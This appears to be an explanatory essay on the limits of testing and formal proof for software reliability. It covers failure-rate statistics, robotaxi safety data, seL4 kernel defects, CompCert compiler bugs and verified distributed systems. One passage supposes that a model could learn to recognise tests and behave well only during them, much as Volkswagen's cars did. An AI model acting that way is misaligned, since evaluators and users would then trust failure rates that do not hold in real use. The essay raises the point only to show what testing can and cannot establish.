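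A program usually fails less often after each repair, but later repairs take longer to reach and achieve less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli used, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system. By its 130th failure, testers had run it almost twelve times as long as by its 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure was less than four times as long.

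Faster testing helps when a system seldom receives an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could spend 16 days testing a system that gets one input a month. A flight-control computer gets about ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made far more extensive testing feasible. But testers then have to trust the test equipment and the method for judging each answer, and doubts about those can limit confidence more than the number of tests does.

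A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

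Testers also cannot easily check whether a particular set of versions is independent. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Testers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

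Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion of a system should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. By their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Engineers who need a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially have believed the system was that reliable before they started testing.

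A developer's track record could justify some of that belief, but not much. If a method has succeeded on all of its first n projects, a similar calculation puts the chance that it will succeed on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next project is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

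De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had challenged verifiers to produce objective evidence that proof was at least as effective as testing. Butler and Finelli's argument implies that no experiment could settle this for the most critical systems, because measuring the results of either approach would take the same impractically large number of hours. They concluded that engineers choosing between formal verification and redundant versions would have to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can check.

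Regulators have handled the problem in different ways. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini criticised set no numerical target for software errors and recommended good practice instead. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to demonstrate that level, and testers can often run that many. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

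### Hundreds of millions of miles

Self-driving cars are learned systems for which the required testing is less impractical. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

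Testing requires the fewest miles if self-driving cars have no fatal crashes. If they do have some but are 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles (at 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the simplest comparison would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

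Ten years later, one company has driven about that far with paying passengers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo says its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million in July. Kalra and Paddock's condition also requires that nobody die, but Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

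The evidence for that combined category is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets, or about 3 crashes instead of 58, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

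No proof available today could replace this evidence. The driving tested the whole car, including its sensors, its chips and the network's actual weights, among real pedestrians and cyclists. Barwise doubted that anyone could model a program's surroundings and users well enough to prove much about them. A road test doesn't need such a model. It also doesn't need a full specification of good driving, because people can recognise a crash without one.

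Other tests depend on answers that are harder to judge. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used collection of very difficult questions for AI models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would have scored about 84% on those questions, so no score on them could demonstrate an error rate of 1%.

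### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound holds only if its assumptions do. Strigini, in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but said that it assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. The trials must also be independent and come from the operating distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs that the system receives in use. These conditions can fail for any software, but they fail especially easily for learned systems.

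Ten thousand video frames from one drive are not ten thousand independent trials, because they all show one route on one afternoon. Language models raise a further problem, because they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. If they had always failed on the same few questions, the two scores would have been about equal. The gap suggests that many of their mistakes occurred on some tries or variants but not others, so a single correct answer was weak evidence that a model would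 get that question right again.

The operating distribution is harder to get right, because it can change after the tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A programmer can read ordinary code to see how it would treat an unfamiliar input, but with a network of billions of weights, people mostly have to try the input. The fault in the maximum network, for example, appeared only when somebody tried larger numbers.

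Much larger models can have gaps of this kind too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports July results on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it ranked highly on tests of reasoning and coding. Waymo's record likewise applies to the conditions in which its cars drove. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the record is little evidence of how they would perform on an unmapped mountain road.

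A failure rate is an average over the distribution of inputs a system usually receives, and an attacker can deliberately change that distribution. If an image classifier fails on one photograph in a million, a test with 100,000 random photographs will probably find no failures. But someone who finds one of the bad photographs can submit it every time. Ordinary programs have this weakness too. The subtraction version of `maximum` might work for years on shop prices and still fail for anyone who enters the right pair of huge numbers. Neural networks make such inputs easier to find, because an attacker with access to the network can adapt the calculation used to reduce error in training and change an image's pixels to increase the error instead. Researchers who certify networks by random sampling have to design their methods with such attackers in mind.

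Frequent retraining undermines the assumption that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time. In ordinary software, a programmer can often show that a change affects only one part. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the earlier failure-free trials were, strictly speaking, trials of a different system. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would have to run one version of its software for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Developers can reasonably argue that each version resembles the last and came from the same process, but this is the track-record argument and has the same limits.

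Finally, a system may be fitted to its tests. Hoare recommended writing more tests than anyone would have time to run and choosing among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure couldn't adapt the program to the tests and neglect the rest of its specification. Developers of learned systems need this precaution even more, because training adapts a model to whatever they measure, and published test questions can end up in its training data. New questions chosen at random deal with that problem, but they don't help if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A model could learn a similar distinction without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Running more trials would then give a tighter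 bound on how often the model fails in tests, but its failure rate in use would remain unknown.

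## What has the proof of the seL4 kernel guaranteed, and where did defects remain?

People can search a proved program for defects and work out why the proof did not rule each one out, even though no test can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. They have been able to do this with the seL4 operating-system kernel since July 29, 2009. Its developers removed the last "sorry" from its proof of functional correctness that day, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. In the proof assistant Isabelle, a "sorry" marks a claim assumed without proof. The code and proofs have been open source since 2014.

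Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Gernot Heiser (2026), who works at UNSW Sydney with the team that created seL4, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, because file systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. Its main job is to keep those programs apart. A program can use a block of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that gives it specific rights over a specific object.

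### From the specification to the machine code

The abstract specification of seL4 covers more than the specification of `maximum`, which had two conditions on one number. It describes what every call to the kernel does to memory, running programs and capabilities. The C code is functionally correct with respect to this specification, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The code therefore can't overrun a buffer or follow a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), because the specification never allows the results of those errors.

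The proof covers the kernel's C code, but processors run the machine code that GCC compiles from it. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably has bugs. The C language is also ambiguous, so a compiler might validly give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof. The seL4 team deals with both problems by translation validation, in which a separate set of tools proves that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code does in the proof. GCC can therefore have bugs, as long as it translated this program correctly.

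Code can follow its specification perfectly and still leak secrets, if the specification lets it. The developers therefore proved three security properties of the specification:

- Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality means that it can't learn information without authorisation.
- Availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources.

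Since the code does only what the specification allows, it has these properties too. They depend on how a designer sets up the system. For example, the kernel can't isolate two programs that the designer has allowed to write to each other's memory. Confidentiality holds only between "domains", which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Like Maurer, Heiser accepts that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect.

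### Why the kernel had to be small

The original proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof script, about 24 lines for every line of C. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, not counting work on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, as the developers extended them to security properties and new kinds of processor. Heiser says the cost was no higher than that of engineering high-assurance code by traditional methods, which involve no proof, but that only very reusable software can justify it.

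Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. A likely reason is that every operation has to preserve the conditions that all the other operations rely on, so n operations and n conditions give n² combinations to check. A specification a thousand times as large would then take a million times the work of the original proof, or about 11 million person-years.

In theory, dividing a system into modules reduces the total effort. If k equal modules each have a specification of size n/k, the effort is proportional to k(n/k)², or n²/k, so four modules would need a quarter of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. If they added up to one and a half times the original, four modules would need 56% of the work. A very small kernel is also hardly divisible into modules, because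 its functions depend so heavily on one another.

Programs that run on seL4 are much easier to divide into parts than the kernel itself. Heiser's group has built an operating system called LionsOS from separate components, most of them under 500 lines long. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver, and a second-year student wrote it. seL4 stops one component from altering another's memory, so people can verify each component separately. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, verifying these components with automatic tools looks feasible.

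### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *Verification* page lists five assumptions, and Heiser adds two further limits:

- **Assembly code.** A small part of the kernel is in assembly language, and the proof assumes that it is correct.
- **Boot code.** The same goes for the code that prepares the machine at startup.
- **Machine interface.** The kernel has to manage caches, which are small, fast memories holding copies of data from main memory. It also has to save one program's registers (the processor's own storage slots) before another program runs. The proof assumes that both work.
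- **Hardware.** The chip must behave as its manual says. Overheating, radiation or deliberate tampering can break this assumption.
- **Direct memory access.** Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, so the designer has to restrict them by other means.
- **One core.** The proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, although most modern processors have several.
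- **Timing.** The formal descriptions of processors leave out how long instructions take. A program that works out a secret by measuring delays is therefore outside the confidentiality proof.

Some knowledge about hardware also becomes outdated. Heiser's group calculated a guaranteed upper limit on how long the kernel could take to respond on an Arm processor. Arm then stopped publishing how long its instructions take, so the group couldn't keep the analysis current. The group has recently redone the work for RISC-V, a processor design with open-source versions.

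### Where the security defects were

The seL4 Foundation describes seven security defects in three sets of release notes: three in *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), one in *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and three in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The proofs cover only some configurations of the kernel, where a configuration is the choice of processor and features it is built with.

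| Version | Defect | Result | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Null pointer when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | Crash | Unverified configuration (Arm, several cores) |
| 13 | Cache operation on memory that isn't writable | Crash | Unverified configuration (64-bit Arm) |
| 13 | Cleared memory not flushed fully to main memory | Old contents still visible | Proof assumption (caches) |
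| 14 | Faulty record-keeping for virtual processors | Crash | Unverified configuration (x86) |
| 16 | Cache operation on memory that is no longer mapped | Crash | Proof assumption (caches) |
| 16 | Failed switch into a virtual machine | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | Unverified configuration (x86) |
| 16 | Register not saved between programs | One program can overwrite another's value | Proof assumption (context switching) |

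Four of the seven defects were in unverified configurations, three were in parts that the proof assumes to be correct, and none was in proved code. The worst let a virtual machine and the program managing it take over the kernel. The developers introduced it in version 13, when they added support for 64-bit virtual machines without a proof.

The unverified configurations make a useful comparison because the same project maintains them and they share much of their code with the verified ones. The null-pointer crash in version 13 is the kind of error that a proof of functional correctness rules out. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because multiple cores and virtual machines are hard to program for, and the Foundation said that the configuration with the null pointer had not been thoroughly tested.

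Two of the version 16 defects affected verified configurations. The first occurred on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel keeps page tables that map the addresses a program uses to physical blocks of memory, called frames. A program with enough authority could map a frame and a page table, then unmap the page table, which left it with a stale capability for a frame that was no longer mapped. If the program then asked the kernel to perform a cache operation on that frame, the kernel didn't check whether the mapping still existed. The processor raised a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had this defect. The proof didn't expose it because it assumed that cache operations work, so the fault couldn't occur in the mathematical model.

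In the other case, the kernel failed to save and restore the `PAR_EL1` register when it switched between programs. Arm processors use this register to report the result of an address lookup. If one guest operating system wrote to the register and the kernel switched to another before the first had read the value back, the second guest could overwrite that value. Ordinary applications were unaffected, and the Foundation rated the severity as medium. But the bug let one guest change another's data without authorisation, which integrity is supposed to prevent. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification project, had completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm more than a year before the fix.

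Neither case contradicts a theorem, because an assumption was false in each, but both contradict what a reader might take the theorems to mean. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that verification rules out kernel crashes, although a program could then still crash a verified 32-bit Arm kernel. He had also said that users must trust the assumptions, but a reader who remembers the guarantee can easily forget that condition.

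### No defects in proved code

The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs were finished. Heiser's rule of thumb is that 10,000 lines of ordinary code would contain 10 to 30 bugs. The Foundation also says that seL4's unverified configurations have fewer defects than normal software, but that testers and users have found defects in every class of code the proofs leave out.

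This is strong evidence that the proofs work as intended. A proof could have been worthless if Isabelle had accepted a false step or the developers had misunderstood C. Either mistake might have shown up as a bug in proved code during more than 15 years of testing and use. The count is weaker evidence that users got what they wanted, because it excludes errors in the specification.

At least one such error seems to have occurred. Commenters in *The SeL4 Microkernel*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, described a defect that made the kernel overwrite a message it had just created. The specification allowed this, so the code and the proof agreed, and the developers had to change both to stop it. The version 13 notes probably refer to the same fix, since they list nine operations that no longer overwrite a register holding information about a message. One commenter asked whether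 a bridge collapse is any less of a failure if the builders followed the specification. Another replied that the error affected a program's registers and didn't corrupt the kernel itself. That would limit the damage, but the program would still have received the wrong answer.

Proving a further property can expose problems that an earlier proof missed. In some circumstances, the kernel undid changes that a program had made to a virtual machine's timer. Ryan Barry found this while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm, as did Alison Felizzi independently of him. The functional correctness proof for that processor came before the integrity proofs, so it had apparently missed the fault. Either the specification allowed the fault or the fault lay in the machine interface.

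For version 17, released later in 2026, the developers fixed more problems in unverified configurations and audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of these issues. It mentioned no defect in proved code in its announcement, but the audit isn't a strong test of the proofs because it mainly covered parts outside them.

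Comparing the number of flaws in Linux and seL4 can easily mislead, because most of the difference could come from size alone. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported in November 2026 that an automated search had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a local user gain extra privileges. Heiser says that a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times the size of a microkernel such as seL4. If seL4 had the same density of these flaws as Linux, it would have about one. However, the developers would have had less reason to keep seL4 so small if they had not needed a proof.

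### What the developers still test

The seL4 Foundation runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Many of them exercise parts that the proof assumes to be correct, such as cache management, or configurations without a proof. Others run proved code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended. These tests can show that a kernel call behaves in an inconvenient or surprising way, which no proof against the same specification could reveal. Tests can also catch a bad change before anyone spends time trying to prove it correct.

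seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft outside the laboratory for years. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, DARPA, the American defence research agency, invited hackers to "steal" a drone that ran it, and none succeeded. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows how hard the most capable attackers tried. The Chinese car maker NIO has sold cars with seL4 since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60, and another company has built it into air-to-ground communication equipment.

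Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most successful users have either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. A product that contains seL4 also contains much unproved software. The kernel can stop a faulty driver from altering the braking software's memory, for example, but it can't ensure that the braking software brakes at the right moment.

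### Keeping a proof up to date

Developers have maintained the seL4 proofs through 17 years of changes to the kernel, though De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that a proof would survive even a one-line change to a program. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Releases* page, a new development version comes out whenever changed code passes the tests and proofs. The Foundation guarantees working proofs only for numbered releases, and it records which versions of the proofs and Isabelle go with each one.

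Large changes take much longer. The biggest recent one supports "mixed-criticality" systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor. Suppose a control program needs 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. If it always had priority, it might hold the processor for the full 20 milliseconds, and network packets could get lost. With the new feature, a designer can let the network driver interrupt the control program, but for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver then takes at most 20% of the processor's time, which leaves enough for the control program.

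This feature required changes throughout the kernel. Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027, but Proofcraft completed the functional-correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. Developers could use the feature long before the proof was complete. The version 13 notes of 2024 list repairs to it, including one for code that used memory after releasing it. According to the version 16 notes, work on the new proofs uncovered a number of the problems fixed in that release. Proofcraft calls the feature indispensable for uses such as cars, so anyone relying on the proof needs to know which configuration a car runs and when that configuration was proved.

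The proof has sometimes limited what the kernel could do. To prove confidentiality, the developers required a schedule that gave each domain a fixed amount of time for as long as the system ran. Designers found this awkward, because a virtual machine may need long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards, when it has to respond quickly. Proofcraft changed the kernel so that a system can load a new schedule while running, and revised the proof to match. Version 15 introduced the change in March 2026. The seL4 Foundation (2026) explained that users of the old arrangement had to replace their schedule files with new code.

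The developers have also changed the kernel to suit the proofs. In version 13 they merged several kinds of page-table object on 64-bit Arm, partly because a smaller implementation would be easier to verify. This is a harmless case of what the critics feared, that programmers would adjust a program and its specification until the two agreed. The change made the program simpler, and the security proofs separately check the specification.

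Moving the proofs to another processor is slow too. Proofcraft proved functional correctness for 64-bit Arm in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The seL4 proofs have kept up with a changing program, which critics said a proof couldn't do, but updating them has taken specialists and outside funding, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines. Multicore processors remain a problem. Proofcraft is working on a proof for a setup that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which avoids reasoning about several cores inside one kernel.

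## What did testing find in verified compilers and other proved software?

The seL4 team proves that GCC translated one program correctly. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler that came out in 2008, proved that it translates every program correctly, subject to some conditions. Ordinary C compilers do the same job without a proof, so testers can give CompCert and these compilers the same programs and compare the results.

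### What CompCert's theorem promises

Under CompCert's theorem, if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the source, as Monniaux and Boulmé explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). Undefined behaviour includes reading past the end of an array, after which the C standard allows any behaviour. Because the theorem covers only successful compilations, CompCert may reject a valid program, or crash while compiling it, without contradicting the theorem.

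The theorem also implies that the compiler preserves the programmer's mistakes. If a C version of `maximum` returns the smaller number, the assembly code must return it too.

Most of CompCert is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, which can express both programs and proofs about them. A tool converts these programs into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the developers link them with some handwritten OCaml code. They didn't have to prove every difficult algorithm correct. For example, CompCert uses an unproved program to decide which variables to keep in the processor's registers, then runs a proved check of the answer. If the check finds an error, CompCert stops compiling instead of producing incorrect code.

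### Testing compilers with random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the numbers. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which.

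The vote is meaningful only if the program has exactly one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more cases in which compilers may choose between several meanings, so Csmith has to generate programs that don't depend on any of them. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from this requirement.

A vote can also give the wrong answer if compilers share mistakes, as the independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggested this was because most compiler bugs are in the optimiser, which rewrites a program to make it faster, and different compilers' optimisers work on very different internal representations.

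They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, so that 1 was treated as larger.

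CompCert had bugs too. It miscompiled a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer that equals 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the function returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which reads C text and works out its meaning. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover these conversions.

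Two further bugs came from an incomplete specification. A PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. The processor specification omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an offset of −44,432 without violating its theorem. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the early 2011 development version of CompCert and found no case where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with that result. It also had none of the optimiser bugs they had found in all the others.

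### What a clean run can't show

The comparison was less one-sided than it sounds, because fixing many of the bugs that Csmith exposed made LLVM, an unproved compiler, far more reliable. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code in 7.5% of tests, while LLVM 2.8, which included the fixes, did so in only 0.0002%, or about two per million. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the tests did not cover how any compiler handled those.

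John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later compiled a million random programs with CompCert 2.0 and, for comparison, with GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang. CompCert and Clang made no mistakes, and GCC made one. None of the three compilers made a mistake in a second run of a million programs, in which CompCert 2.1 used inlining. This optimisation copies one function's body into another, and CompCert's main developer had once expected it to be very hard to prove correct.

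By the rule of three, a million test programs without a miscompilation put the failure rate below three in a million, and Clang met that bound without a proof. But Regehr had turned off optimisation in GCC and Clang, while CompCert was optimising throughout. He expected GCC and Clang each to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on.

Claude's C Compiler, which was written by an AI, is an even clearer warning against relying on clean test runs. In a small early test, it produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr (2026) tested it with YARPGen, a similar tool, and had the AI model Codex repair each bug. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more wrong code. Nobody had proved anything about this compiler, and Regehr was sure it still had kinds of bugs that neither tool could find.

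The location of CompCert's bugs is therefore the better evidence for its proof. The same testers, running the same random programs through the same compiler, found wrong code from the unproved parts and none from the proved parts. When an ordinary compiler passes such tests, we have no comparable reason to expect its optimiser to handle untested programs correctly.

People also disagree about whether bugs that only random programs reveal matter. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes one camp that regards every miscompilation as a ticking bomb. The other camp expects developers' own tests and heavy everyday use to expose the serious ones, much as Hoare argued about software in general. Yang and colleagues replied that unusual code can still be important. Operating-system kernels, embedded systems and automatically generated programs all stray from the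 paths that ordinary tests cover. Finding such bugs has also become cheaper. Lebar's *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026) described a search that could cost $10,000 in an afternoon. Days later, Lebar estimated that a newer AI model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

### Where CompCert can still fail

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. They found no bugs in the proved parts. Most of the bugs they did find were in the last step, where unproved code turns CompCert's internal list of instructions into text.

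| Stage | Proved? | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading C text, resolving names and types | Partly | `sizeof` measured the wrong variable |
| Optimising and translating | Yes | None |
| Describing what processor instructions do | Assumed | Wrong rule for a PowerPC register |
| Expanding compound instructions, such as memory copies | No | Wrong code on four processor families |
| Printing instructions as text | No | Inputs to a multiply-and-add in the wrong order |

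The `sizeof` bug shows how wrong code can get past a correct proof. In the program that exposed it, a global array `t` had three bytes. A single line in the main function declared a new four-byte `t` and then an array `s` of length `sizeof(t)`.

1. Under C's rules, the new `t` replaces the old one as soon as the program has declared it, even for the rest of the same line. So `s` should have had four bytes.
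2. An unproved pass in CompCert's front end looked up `t`, found the global array and gave `s` three bytes.
3. The proved passes received a legal program in which `s` had three bytes, and translated it faithfully.
4. The program returned 3 as the size of `s` when it should have returned 4.

A programmer who then copied the new `t` into `s` would have written one byte past the end of `s`. That write is undefined behaviour in the program given to the proved passes, so the theorem would have guaranteed nothing about the result.

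Some errors in CompCert's specifications did no harm at first. *CompCert 3.5* (2019), the release notes from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, reports mistakes in its mathematical models of the PowerPC and x86 processors. The compiler's output was correct, but its developers had proved it correct against the wrong description. Monniaux and Boulmé found similar mistakes in the lists of registers that certain compound instructions overwrite. CompCert never kept anything important in the registers missing from those lists. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that did, proved it correct, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

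CompCert's proof also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. A proved optimisation could therefore, in theory, delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. The proof doesn't cover calls between code from CompCert and code from another compiler, and the two compilers may store a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register differently. Heiser has explained that seL4's developers don't rely on CompCert partly because they can't be certain that its proof and theirs are based on the same meaning of C.

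Monniaux and Boulmé could not trace any CompCert bug to Rocq's logic or its conversion tool, though they noticed that academics give both a lot of attention. Ordinary unit tests of the code that prints instructions would have been more useful.

Recent defects have mostly been of familiar kinds. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) fixed an internal check that failed on some Arm functions with many floating-point arguments. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.16* (September 2025) corrected rare errors in reading C text and setting initial values. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) fixed arithmetic that the front end does during compilation and the use of memory instructions that 64-bit Arm processors don't support. It also fixed case labels in `switch` statements, which choose between several cases. If the statement tests an unsigned 32-bit number, a case labelled −1 should match 4,294,967,295,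 but the front end had not been converting the labels. This is close to the front-end mistake that Csmith exposed 15 years earlier.

The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that its compiler had qualified for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners. For the first time, developers of critical flight software could use their choice of compiler as evidence for certification. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the project called it a huge effort.

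### Proved protocols on unproved networks

A distributed system runs on several machines that should act as one, even if some crash or messages get lost. The protocols that keep the machines in agreement are hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems whose developers had proved their implementations of such protocols correct. They read the code and used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random or hostile inputs. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious system errors.

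They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of them could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked for such bugs in particular. Mature distributed systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but testing with Csmith showed the same contrast in CompCert.

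One bug in Verdi could destroy data. After every 1,000 events, a Verdi server saved a complete copy of its state to disk and cleared its log. The code erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps would lose both copies.

The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. If a client gets no reply, it may send the same request again, and the server shouldn't carry it out twice. IronFleet's program handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and didn't consider the feature part of the guarantee they were proving. Users who expected the feature would have got no warning from the proof if a later change had broken it.

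One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved source. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server called a function to list the missed requests. The function called itself once per entry, and each call used more of the stack, a limited area of memory, until none was left and the leader crashed. The lagging server could then crash each new leader in the same way and eventually bring down the whole system. The proof established which list the function would return, but it assumed that memory never runs out. Hoare's early proofs had a similar gap, since they showed only that any answer the program produced would be right.

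### A compression library with one unproved part

AI agents now write proved software as well as test it. A team of ten agents built lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) gives back the original. A library that copied files unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format.

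*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code 105,823,818 times with 16 fuzzers. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two faults in code that the proofs didn't cover.

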